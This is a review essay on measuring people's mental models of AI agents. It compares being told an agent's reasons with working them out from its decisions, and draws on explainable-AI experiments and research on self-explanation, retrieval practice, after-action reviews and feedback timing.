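# Reviewing an AI agent's decisions or being told the reasons: what each teaches people about how the agent behaves

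## What is being compared, and how understanding is measured

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot that carries parcels, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. People who work with an agent need some idea of how it behaves so that they know when to step in and when to leave it alone. They can get this from a direct explanation, which is a ready-made account of why the agent acts as it does, or they can examine what the agent did and how it turned out, and draw their own conclusions. Self-explanation (a learner's own statement of why something happened) and the after-action review (a structured debrief) are both examples of the second approach.

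Suppose a delivery robot normally drives straight down Mill Street. One afternoon it turns off before the school and follows the canal path, which adds six minutes to the trip. It does this because the school has just let out and its policy, the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, penalizes crowded pavements.

Four people encounter a delivery robot's detour in different ways. As the robot turns, the customer gets a message on her phone saying that the pavement is crowded and the robot is taking the canal path. The shopkeeper reads the same sentence that evening in a report on the day's trips. A remote operator sees only the camera picture, with no reason given, and has ten seconds to allow or stop the turn. The next morning, a trainee gets the recording and a map and has to work out why the robot left its route.

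### Timing and activity

These people differ in when they learn about the detour, and also in what they have to do to learn it.

| | While the agent acts | After it has acted |
|---|---|---|
| **The person receives the reason** | Explanation during the action (the customer) | Post-hoc explanation (the shopkeeper) |
| **The person works the reason out** | Live review (the operator) | Retrospective review (the trainee) |

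Comparing the customer with the trainee changes both timing and activity. If the trainee predicts the robot better, the reason could be the delay, the effort of working things out, or the half hour he spent against her five seconds. Many studies have this design. A clean test of timing would compare the customer with the shopkeeper, and a clean test of activity would compare the shopkeeper with the trainee, with equal time and the same recording. Even then, live and retrospective reviews differ in what the reviewer knows as well as in timing, because the trainee knows that the parcel arrived and the operator had to judge without knowing.

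The rows of the table overlap. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for a US defence research programme, warned that experimental procedures tacitly make participants explain things to themselves. A customer who is asked to predict the robot's next turn will start to reason about the message, which makes her situation somewhat more like the trainee's. If the trainee has the explanation open in another window, he is still doing retrospective review.

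The columns also need a defined unit, because "during" and "after" mean little without one. The unit here is the single decision, so a message sent ten seconds after the turn comes after the decision, even though it comes during the trip. An agent takes many actions, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists the points at which an explanation could come: during planning, between planning and execution, after some or all of the actions, or at the very end. It calls the choice an open area of research. Delay can also change the setting. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, describe a man who fails several times to get coffee from a smart machine and gives up. The notification about it reaches him later, through an app, when he is no longer at the machine to try again.

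"Post-hoc" can have two meanings. In machine learning, it usually describes an explanation computed from a model that has already been trained. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, use it this way, and treat explanation "after the task" as a separate matter of when the person sees it. An explanation can be post-hoc in one sense but not the other. A heat map computed from a robot's trained neural network and shown to the operator while the robot is acting is post-hoc only in the machine-learning sense, whereas a printout of the exact rule the robot followed, read the next day, is post-hoc only in timing. Rosenfeld and Richardson note that separating the explanation from the model can reduce faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation's logic matches the model's. Giving an explanation late does not by itself reduce faithfulness. Below, a post-hoc explanation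 is one that comes after the action, except where the text flags the machine-learning sense.

### Mental models

Both ways of learning give a person a mental model, which is a set of beliefs about how the agent works that the person uses to predict and judge it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) describe it as the user's understanding of the AI system. Schrills and Franke (2020) write in *How to Answer Why* that people typically form such models by watching a system in use, and that what matters is how well the models match the way it really functions.

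Mistaken beliefs about an agent can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to leave out). The agent can read them, so the programmer may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company.

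A functional mental model describes how a system behaves, and a structural one describes how it works inside. The distinction is useful, although Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found it too narrow, because people also reason about AI by analogy and as if it were a person. Suppose the trainee concludes that the robot avoids Mill Street at half past three. That functional model works fairly well on weekdays in term time. But the robot counts people with its camera rather than following a timetable, and only someone who knows this will expect a detour on the Saturday of the street fair.

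### Ways of testing a mental model

The commonest objective check is a prediction test. In the version that Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call next-action prediction, a person sees a situation and says what the agent will do. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for results.) The score is plain accuracy:

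A = C / N

where N is the number of test cases and C is the number in which the person's answer matches the agent's action. The cases should be new ones, or the test measures memory for particular trips.

The formula's result is easy to misread. In an invented example, the robot has four possible moves at a junction and goes straight on in 70 of 100 test cases.

| | Correct when the robot goes straight on (70 cases) | Correct when it does anything else (30 cases) | Accuracy |
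|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 17.5 on average | 7.5 on average | 25% |
| Always answering "straight on" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Person A | 70 | 2 | 72% |
| Person B | 48 | 20 | 68% |

Person A does much better than chance but only two points better than someone who always predicts that the robot will go straight on. The share of the possible improvement over a baseline that a person achieves is (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline). For Person A, this is 63% when the baseline is chance and 7% when it is always predicting the most common action. Person B scores lower than that constant answer but clearly knows something about detours, which are the cases people would want to predict. A study should therefore report accuracy separately for common and uncommon actions. Gyevnar and Towers also advise adding a group that gets no explanation, to show whether people's answers are close to random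 or biased in certain cases.

Randomness in the agent also limits how accurately people can predict what it will do. If the robot takes the canal path six times in ten from exactly the same situation, nobody can expect to predict its choice there correctly more than 60% of the time, however well they understand the robot.

Next-action prediction has other weaknesses. Agents take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a person may predict each action correctly without understanding the goal. The test also can't measure understanding if the explanation names the action. Gyevnar and Towers therefore describe alternative tests, in which people pick the agent's overall goal from a list, predict its next sub-goal, or say what would have to change in the situation for the agent to act differently.

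Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the goal test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for dying quickly. A hundred people then looked at game situations with explanations and picked the agent's goal. The four goals came up equally often, so guessing or always giving the same answer would score 25% on average. People scored 53.0% with a video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation from its training, 34.9% with a summary of the rewards it expected, 28.7% with a sentence naming its next action, and 22.5% with a heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced it.

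People's preference for certain answers distorted the results even in this balanced design. With the next-action sentence, they answered "survive" in 144 of all 400 cases. Someone who ignored the explanation and answered "survive" at that rate would have scored 36% on the survival agent. People scored 46.5% on that agent, which is well above chance but only 10.5 percentage points above that baseline.

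Predicting whether the agent will succeed or fail in a given case is a narrower test and often a more practical one. Base rates matter more here. If the robot delivers 95 parcels in 100, a person who always predicts success is 95% accurate but never catches a failure, so the more useful measures are failures caught and false alarms raised. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues as showing that people with an accurate idea of where an AI goes wrong can override it appropriately, which improves their team's performance.

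Locating faults requires still more understanding. Anyone can see that a parcel ended up in the canal, but identifying which decision put it there, and whether the camera, the map or the policy was at fault, requires understanding how the parts fit together. Mueller and colleagues singled out detecting bugs and oddities as a promising way to evaluate explanations, because it makes people explore the system.

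Researchers can also ask people to describe the agent's reasoning in an interview, by thinking aloud, by teaching it back or by drawing it. In a more structured version, *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) asked participants, after a round of predictions, to rate how relevant parchment colour, word count and year of creation had each been to an AI's decision. Such ratings test a person's mental model directly, unlike predictions. The two measures can give different results, since a person may predict well by intuition but describe the reasoning badly, or recite the right factors without being able to apply them. Mueller and colleagues recommend following prediction tasks with interviews, which seems sensible.

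The last measure, self-rated understanding, is the easiest to collect. Hoffman and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure what they call explanation satisfaction, the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Researchers still use items of this kind. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people read about an autonomous drone that flew towards a charging station, and rated their agreement with "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision" from 1 to 5.

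Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's rated understanding of an explanation and their accuracy with it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict the output of a sentiment classifier, a program that labels the feeling expressed in a text, while varying the explanations and the amount of randomness. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how accurately people predicted it. More randomness made the predictions less accurate but did not make the system feel less predictable. Still, people who found the system more predictable did predict it more accurately, whereas those who trusted it more predicted it less accurately.

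Self-ratings of understanding call for particular caution when one group receives explanations and the other has to work out the agent's behavior from its decisions. Schuff and colleagues cite research by Deslauriers and colleagues in which university students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. If people who study AI agents react in the same way, their self-ratings will overstate how much they learn from explanations and understate how much they learn from reviewing decisions.

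### Retention and transfer

A test taken straight after the lesson, with the explanation still on screen, shows how much the explanation helps people while they can see it. Retention is how much understanding remains after a delay, once the explanation or the replay is gone. Suppose untrained people predict the robot's actions with 50% accuracy, and trained people reach 80% on the day and 65% two weeks later. Training added 30 points at first and 15 remain, so people have lost half of the gain. Dividing 65 by 80 would overstate retention at about four-fifths, because it includes the 50% that people achieve without training.

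Transfer is the use of what one has learned in situations that differ from those studied. In near transfer, only the details differ, as when a trainee who studied the school crowd on Mill Street has to predict what the robot will do about a bus queue on Station Road. In far transfer, the new situation looks quite different and only the underlying principle carries over, as when the same policy steers a cart through a hospital and the trainee has to predict what it will do in a corridor at visiting time. There is no sharp line between near and far transfer, so a study's test cases matter more than its label. The correct answers also have to come from what the agent actually does, because policies can behave oddly in unfamiliar situations, and a trainee who applies the principle perfectly will still predict wrongly if the robot doesn't follow it.

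Sanchez, Yun and colleagues cite older research on computing devices, which found that understanding a device's inner mechanism improved retention and the transfer of skill. Finding out whether the same holds for AI agents would require experiments with a delayed test.

### Learning the agent and learning its task

Someone who watches the robot for a month may become a better courier by learning the short cuts and when the pavements are crowded. But this may not help her predict that the robot will mistake wet paving for open water. Another person may know all of the robot's weaknesses and still be bad at delivering parcels.

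A test of how well someone understands the agent compares their answers with what the agent will do, while a test of task skill compares them with the best action. If the agent acts perfectly, both tests have the same correct answers, so a strong chess player will predict a strong chess program fairly well on the first day, without having learned anything about the program. When the agent errs, the correct answers differ, and skill can even mislead because the expert expects the good move. The agent's mistakes are therefore the most informative test cases, and it is hard to tell from a study without them whether people learned about the agent or got better at the task.

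Holstein and Satzger make the same distinction in their theoretical framework. They separate a person's mental model of the domain from their mental model of how the AI processes information, and add a third, of how the person's strengths and the AI's complement each other. Their example is an engineer whose AI system flags an anomaly in a factory. She knows that the system reacts to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise (knowledge of the AI). She also knows that this pattern in winter usually means someone opened a window (knowledge of the domain). She dismisses the alarm, which she could not do safely without both pieces of knowledge. Holstein and Satzger propose, and leave for others to test, that the three models influence one another and that each has a different source: context about the data for the domain, transparent reasoning for the AI, and feedback on performance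 for their complementary strengths.

Studies that use people's performance to measure their understanding blur the difference between the two. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) notes that Bansal and colleagues took performance as an indicator of how accurate people's mental models were. That can work where success depends on knowing when to overrule the AI, but elsewhere it is risky. If a person gets 70% of cases right alone and the AI gets 90%, the person can gain 20 percentage points by accepting everything the AI proposes, with no idea of how it works. Gyevnar and Towers make the related point that when people and agents work as a team, their scores can rise without any explanation.

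The two aims can also conflict when time is short. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe a person buying shares online under time pressure. A detailed explanation would give the buyer more confidence, but the price may change while they read it.

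## What research on human learning predicts

Psychologists and education researchers have long compared working things out with being told. They studied schoolchildren learning decimals, medical students learning to diagnose, and soldiers reviewing an exercise, so their results don't apply directly to people who review an AI agent's decisions or read its reasons. They do offer suggestions about what to expect from each method, though these suggestions conflict.

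### Findings that favour working things out

Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, asked 14 pupils aged about 13 to explain each line of a text on blood circulation as they read it, while ten others read the same text twice. Between tests before and after the reading, the explainers gained 32% and the re-readers gained 22%. All the pupils who explained a lot ended up with a correct mental model of the circulation, but many of the others did not. Explaining a text is usually thought to help because it makes readers fill in steps the text leaves out, and makes them more likely to notice when a sentence contradicts what they believed.

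Twenty-four pupils is a very small sample, and explaining every line takes longer than reading twice. But the result has held up. Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.55. (An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

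The benefit of self-explanation can also last for months. In *Comparative Effects of Test-Enhanced Learning and Self-Explanation on Long-Term Retention* (Larsen, Butler and Roediger, 2013), 47 medical students studied four clinical topics once a week for four weeks, using a different method for each topic. Six months later, they scored 20% on the topic they had only reviewed from a sheet and 29% on the one they had also explained to themselves (d = 0.68). They scored higher on the topics they had been tested on, with 36% for tests alone and 40% for tests with self-explanation.

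The advantage of the tests is an example of retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. The standard experiment is in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006). In its first version, 120 students read two short passages, then reread one and wrote down what they could remember of the other. They were not told what they had got wrong. Five minutes later they recalled more of the passage they had reread (81% against 75%). After two days they recalled more of the passage they had tried to recall (68% against 54%), and the same was true after a week (56% against 42%, d = 0.83).

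A second version, with 180 students, varied how much of the time went on tests.

| Activity in four successive periods | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week | Share forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading four times | 83% | 40% | 52% |
| Reading three times, then one test | 78% | 56% | 28% |
| Reading once, then three tests | 71% | 61% | 14% |

The students who only read the passage went through it about 14 times on average, while those who took three tests read it 3.4 times. More exposure therefore can't explain the result, and Roediger and Karpicke conclude that the act of recalling itself protects the memory. The students didn't expect this benefit. When asked how well they would remember the passage in a week, those who only read it rated themselves 4.8 out of 7, and those who took three tests rated themselves 4.0.

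Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation is very different from remembering a passage of text. In *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, Pan and Rickard (2018) analyzed 192 effect sizes from 122 experiments and found that what people learn from tests can carry over to different contexts, even when they are compared with people who saw the material again.

Studying mistakes can also help. An erroneous example is a worked solution with an error that the pupil has to find, explain and correct. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tries both this method and self-explanation on people learning about robots, and describes how McLaren and colleagues built their erroneous examples. They took common misconceptions from earlier research, such as the belief that a decimal with more digits must be larger (so 0.34 is larger than 0.9), and worked through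 problems as if those misconceptions were true. The pupil then has to confront the faulty rule, which they might still believe after studying a correct example.

In *Using Erroneous Examples to Improve Mathematics Learning with a Web-Based Tutoring System*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) tested the method on 208 middle-school pupils. Half corrected a fictional pupil's mistakes, and the rest solved equivalent problems and got feedback. The groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, but a week later the pupils who had corrected mistakes scored well above the others (d = 0.62), even though they liked the material less.

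Everyone in these experiments, though, received some kind of instruction. Chi's pupils had the text, Roediger and Karpicke's students had read the passage before being tested, and a tutoring program corrected the pupils learning decimals. The experiments show that people learn more when they do something with an explanation than when they just reread it. They provide much less evidence about what a trainee would learn from a recording and a map without an explanation.

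### After-action reviews in human teams

The after-action review looks closer to the trainee's situation, because it starts from events rather than a text. The US Army devised it to assess soldiers' decisions. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to AI agents. In the version the paper starts from, a facilitator sets the rules and explains the objectives. The group then goes through what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it.

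Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants or teams. They counted a session as a debrief only if people did some of the discovering themselves, so hearing from a coach how to improve did not qualify. Debriefs improved performance by d = 0.67, or by 0.54 without three unusually large results. The paper calls the first figure a 25% improvement, but this means the average person moves from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 75th, not that their score rises by a quarter.

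Debriefs had a larger average effect when performance was rated by a person (1.07) than when it was measured objectively, such as by game scores (0.58). Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of those without one (0.75 against 0.25), but only two small samples had no facilitator.

Keiser and Arthur's later meta-analysis (2021) of 61 studies found a larger overall effect, which Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) give as d = 0.79 in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*. It also covered more kinds of outcome. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for people who work in child welfare, lists knowledge, task performance, attitudes such as confidence, and processes such as communication. The two meta-analyses differ on what makes a review work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli thought structure probably helps but had almost no unstructured debriefs to compare.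 According to QIC-WD, Keiser and Arthur found that the amount of structure makes no difference, but that objective records of the event, such as a video, help. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no benefit from video.

These effects are impressive for sessions that took 18 minutes on average, but they don't show that review works better than explanation. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli compared debriefed people with their own earlier performance or with a group that had no debrief, so an 18-minute lecture on the same events might have worked as well. Many of the studies also lacked random assignment.

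A more important difference for AI agents is that the people in these studies were mostly reviewing what they or their own team had done. A pilot who goes over her landing knows what she was trying to do when she pulled up, but the trainee doesn't know what the robot was responding to when it turned, and no amount of honest discussion will reveal it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also analyzed only performance, so their result is about skill at a task, not understanding of an agent.

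The evidence on retention is thin and rather discouraging. Muñoz and colleagues trained 84 students on a computer simulation of escaping from a burning office building. After each of four practice sessions, one group spent ten minutes answering review questions with a facilitator, and the other read unrelated literature. Both groups saw their scores. About 12 weeks later, all the students returned for a simulated escape from a burning hotel. The review group's average score fell from 1,407 to 1,301, and the other group's from 1,293 to 1,271. After adjustment for starting scores, the review group lost about 56 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

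After the same adjustment, the review group had not improved any faster during training, so it had no extra learning to retain, and this result does not show that what people learn from reviews fades. The reviews did raise people's belief that they had learned. By the last training session, the review group agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have a clear objective for the next session" (4.90 against 4.47 out of 5, d = 1.03).

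Other studies that retested people later had slightly better results. Muñoz and colleagues report that Morgan and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned anaesthetists to a review or no review after a simulated emergency. Six to nine months later, the scores of those who had the review had risen by 3.5%, while the others' scores had not changed. In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning*, a randomized trial with a simulation of newborn resuscitation, the group that had a computer debriefing showed better non-technical skills in the first session (p = 0.02). Its lead in the second session was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

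Results for knowledge are no clearer than those for performance. *Effects of Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation on Nursing Students’ Learning Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found a significant gain in knowledge from simulations with a debriefing (g = 0.36) and a non-significant gain from simulations without one (g = 0.31). The two estimates are nearly the same, though the second is less certain, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the debriefing added knowledge.

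### Findings that favour being told

Cognitive load theory starts from the fact that people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. Khanna and colleagues describe three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, extraneous load comes from how someone presents it, and germane load is the effort of building an organized understanding. Teachers should cut extraneous load to leave room for germane load.

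Reviewing an agent's decisions can involve a lot of extraneous load. The trainee has to keep the map, the time of day and the camera picture in mind while he tests one guess after another about the robot's reasons, and most of that effort teaches him nothing about the robot. With a one-sentence explanation about crowded pavements, he wouldn't have to guess.

Sweller and Cooper (1985), in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, found that students who studied solved algebra problems later solved similar ones faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised solving problems, but had no such advantage on problems with a different structure. The benefit of studying solved problems is known as the worked-example effect. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*,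 found an average effect size of 0.48 across 55 studies.

Barbieri and colleagues also found that correct examples had larger effects than incorrect ones, and that examples had smaller effects when they came with prompts to self-explain. Both findings are awkward for the case for working things out. The second also seems to conflict with another study by Chi's group, which Khanna and colleagues describe. In that study, learners who relied more heavily on examples did worse, and the researchers blamed a lack of self-explanation. The findings could both hold if good students explain examples to themselves anyway and a badly designed prompt only gives them more to do. Narayan notes McLaren's concern that multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank explanations may be too taxing.

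The benefit of guidance also depends on the learner's experience. Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, collected cases where detailed guidance helped beginners but did nothing for experienced learners, or even held them back. An explanation of an agent's decision that helps a new operator may therefore hinder someone who has watched the agent for a year.

*The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (Klahr and Nigam, 2004) compared discovery with instruction as ways for 112 children aged eight to ten to learn that a fair experiment changes one thing at a time. All the children set up ramps and rolled balls down them. One group also heard an adult explain which comparisons were fair and why, while the other experimented alone. Of the children who heard the explanations, 77% mastered the principle, compared with 23% of those who experimented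 alone. A week later, the children who had discovered the principle themselves were no better at judging other pupils' science posters than those who had learned it from the adult.

However, a longer study, *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery* (Dean and Kuhn, 2007), followed children for months and found that a lesson was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to acquire the strategy and keep using it, and that repeated practice mattered more.

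Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) combined the results of many studies in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*. Across 580 comparisons, people who had to discover things without help did worse than people who received explicit instruction (d = −0.38). Across another 360, people who had help with discovery, such as feedback, worked examples or prompts to explain, did better than people taught in other ways (d = 0.30). So how well the trainee learns from the recording depends heavily on the help he gets. He is like the unaided learners if he is left alone with it, but like those who had help if someone asks him to predict each turn, shows him what the robot did and then gives him the reason.

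### When feedback should come

Nobody has found a single best time to give feedback. *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (Kulik and Kulik, 1988) reviewed 53 studies. Immediate feedback usually worked better in classroom studies that used real quizzes and course material. Delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments where people learned the answers to specific test questions. Experiments with word lists favored immediate feedback in some cases and delayed feedback in others.

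Immediate feedback keeps a learner from building on a mistake. If the trainee misreads the robot's first turn, he may misread the next five as well. Delayed feedback gives the learner a second, spaced encounter with the material. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning from Multiple-Choice Tests*, had students read passages and take a multiple-choice test. The students did better on a later test when they had received the correct answers after a delay. Part of such an advantage can be an artefact, because people who get the answer later have often seen it more recently by the final test.

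Immediate feedback can also deprive learners of practice they need. In *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, Schooler and Anderson (1990) taught people a programming language. In one experiment, those who were told about each error immediately finished the training 18% faster than those who were told later, but they were slower on the test and made twice as many errors. They had less practice at noticing and repairing mistakes by themselves, a skill people need when they supervise an agent and no longer have a tutor.

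The answer therefore depends on whether the task lets errors build up, whether the test is immediate or delayed, and whether people have help during the test. Little of this research addresses the timing of reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli say that earlier studies had not adequately covered how soon a debrief follows the event.

### How outcomes mislead, and how explanations do

Someone who reviews a finished decision usually knows how it turned out, and this knowledge distorts their judgment. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to students, giving them all the information the decision-maker had. When the outcome was good, the students rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them. The students who were asked agreed that outcomes should not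 count, but they counted them anyway.

Suppose a game-playing agent has two moves. The first wins 70% of the time and the second wins 50%. The agent plays the first and loses. It chose correctly, but a reviewer who treats every loss as a mistake would condemn this move in about 30 of every 100 games. If the reviewer then had the agent always play the second move, it would win about 20 fewer games in every 100.

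How much should he learn from the loss? If he knows the 70% figure, he should learn nothing about the quality of the move. If he doesn't, suppose he thinks it equally likely that the move wins 70% of the time or only 40%. A loss has a probability of 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so by Bayes' rule:

P(wins 70% | one loss) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/3

His confidence in the move should fall from 50% to about 33%, so he should still be far from certain that it was a blunder. If he watched the move win seven games out of ten, his confidence should rise from 50% to about 86%. He will learn more about the quality of a move from seeing many cases than from studying one at length.

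Hindsight distorts a reviewer's judgment in a different way. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about little-known historical events and judge how likely several outcomes had been. Those who had learned which outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In the game, a reviewer who would have put the chance of losing at 30% beforehand may look back, notice the threatening piece in the corner, and feel sure he would have said 50%. He then overestimates how often similar positions will lead to a loss. He also overestimates how well he can predict the agent, because the loss seems to confirm what he thinks he already knew.

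Outcome bias interferes more with finding faults and deciding when to overrule the agent than with predicting what it will do. The reviewer can wrongly call the move a blunder and still predict correctly that the agent will play it again. A live reviewer, like the operator with ten seconds to stop the robot's turn, avoids both distortions because the outcome has not happened yet. A reviewer watching a recording can partly avoid them by writing down a judgment before seeing the result.

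Explanations have a hazard too, because people can overestimate how well they understand how something works. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one works. After trying, people lowered their ratings. The illusion was stronger for how things work than for facts, procedures or film plots.

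Rozenblit and Keil did not study people who had just received an explanation, so applying their result to the shopkeeper is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. "The pavement was crowded" feels complete, and reading it does not prompt the shopkeeper to ask how the robot detects a crowd or how many people count as one. The trainee runs into those questions as soon as he tries to predict the next detour. He may still settle on a wrong answer that fits every recording he has seen, such as that the robot follows a timetable.

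### Rival predictions about learning an AI agent

Suppose the trainee and the shopkeeper spend equal time on the same detours and then take prediction tests. The two bodies of research lead to different expectations.

| Test | If the learner's effort matters most | If guidance matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situations, same day | Little difference, or the shopkeeper is ahead | The shopkeeper is ahead |
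| Familiar situations, weeks later | The trainee is ahead | The shopkeeper is still ahead, because the trainee may never have found the rule |
| New situations | The trainee is ahead, because he has built a model he can reason with | The shopkeeper is ahead, provided the explanation gave the real cause |
| A more complicated agent, with beginners | The trainee keeps his advantage over time | The trainee falls further behind |

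A same-day test can't distinguish between the two sets of predictions, because both are consistent with a small lead for the shopkeeper. The advantages of retrieval practice and erroneous examples appeared only after a delay, so an experiment that ends after an hour could miss the main benefit of working things out.

Research on human learning predicts that reviewers who look for faults and know the outcomes will blame the agent for sound decisions that turned out badly and overlook poor ones that turned out well. An experimenter could test this by including both kinds of decision and hiding the outcomes from half the reviewers.

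Self-ratings are harder to predict. The rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment expected to remember more than they did, which suggests that people who receive explanations would also overestimate what they had learned. But in the fire simulation, the people who reviewed their performance felt they had learned more, even though they scored no better. Either method could leave people overconfident in their understanding of an agent.

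The research on discovery with help also suggests a third group, who would predict what the robot will do at a junction, watch what it does, and only then read the reason. They should do better on a delayed test than both the trainee and the shopkeeper, because they make the same effort as the trainee and also get the correct rule, as the shopkeeper does. Testing whether the effort itself helps would require another group that gets the same recordings and reasons for the same length of time but isn't asked to predict.

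## Experiments on explanations shown alongside the agent's decisions

Few experiments with AI agents compare people who review an agent's decisions with people who are instead told its reasons. Most experiments test whether people understand an agent better when they see an explanation with each decision than when they see the decision alone. A few others, mostly with cars and robots, vary when the explanation comes.

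### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game and trained an agent to play it. The map has four quadrants, and at each decision point the agent must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses them for damage to itself or its allies. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course, though most had played strategy games.

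For each action a in a situation s, the agent estimates the total reward it can expect from then on, written Q(s, a), and it takes the action with the highest estimate. A single number doesn't show what lies behind the preference. Anderson and colleagues therefore had the agent learn a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The total is their sum:

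Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the types of reward. Reward-decomposition bars show these separate estimates as a bar chart for each action. In an invented example, attacking the large fort might have bars of +120 for damage to enemies and −40 for damage to allies, which makes 80, while attacking the small fort has +70 and −10, which makes 60. Someone who sees the bars can tell that the agent prefers the large fort even though it expects more harm to its allies.

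A saliency map shows which parts of the agent's input affect an estimate most. The researchers altered one property of the situation at a time, such as removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%, and measured how much the estimate changed. The larger the change, the brighter they colored that object on the map.

One group saw the maps, another saw the bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they looked at the game, predicted which object the agent would attack and said why. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. The control group therefore also practised predicting the agent's decisions and learned whether their predictions were right.

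At the end, participants wrote down how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximize its score, was worth 25%. Finer points added a little to the score, and mistakes subtracted a little. People who had seen both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but people who had seen only one display did not. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, to everyone else, they found that the bars helped (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped, from the same kind of comparison, was weaker (p = 0.086).

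The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its allies at random as it explored, and it learned to expect the resulting penalties. The random attacks stopped when training ended, but the agent's estimates still included the penalties, even for many attacks on enemies. The trained agent seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other option, so people could hardly have found the fault by watching it. The eight participants who noticed it had all seen the bars.

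The evidence that the maps gave people a special insight is weaker. Fifteen people mentioned that the agent behaves differently when it is about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so even if the maps made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance that ten or more of the fifteen had seen them.

The results for predictions differed from those for descriptions. No group got better at predicting over the 14 decisions, and the differences between groups largely cancelled out. Four decisions were so easy that at least three-quarters of the control group predicted them correctly. In two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

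In three more decisions, the control group did best and the people with both displays did worst. In one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Someone with both displays tried to weigh the agent's own health, who was a friend and which enemies had more health, and got it wrong. The people with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. The explanations they saw seem to have given them more to say about the agent than they could use to predict it.

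This agent is old and very small by current standards. The bars also require an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each type of reward, which a language model that edits files normally doesn't. Later research somewhat supports combining explanations. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) summarizes work by Schraagen and colleagues, who found that people understood a self-driving car's decisions best when the explanations gave both reasons and causes. Saliency maps alone have done worse. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, for example, people who saw them scored slightly below chance.

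### Better descriptions but some worse predictions

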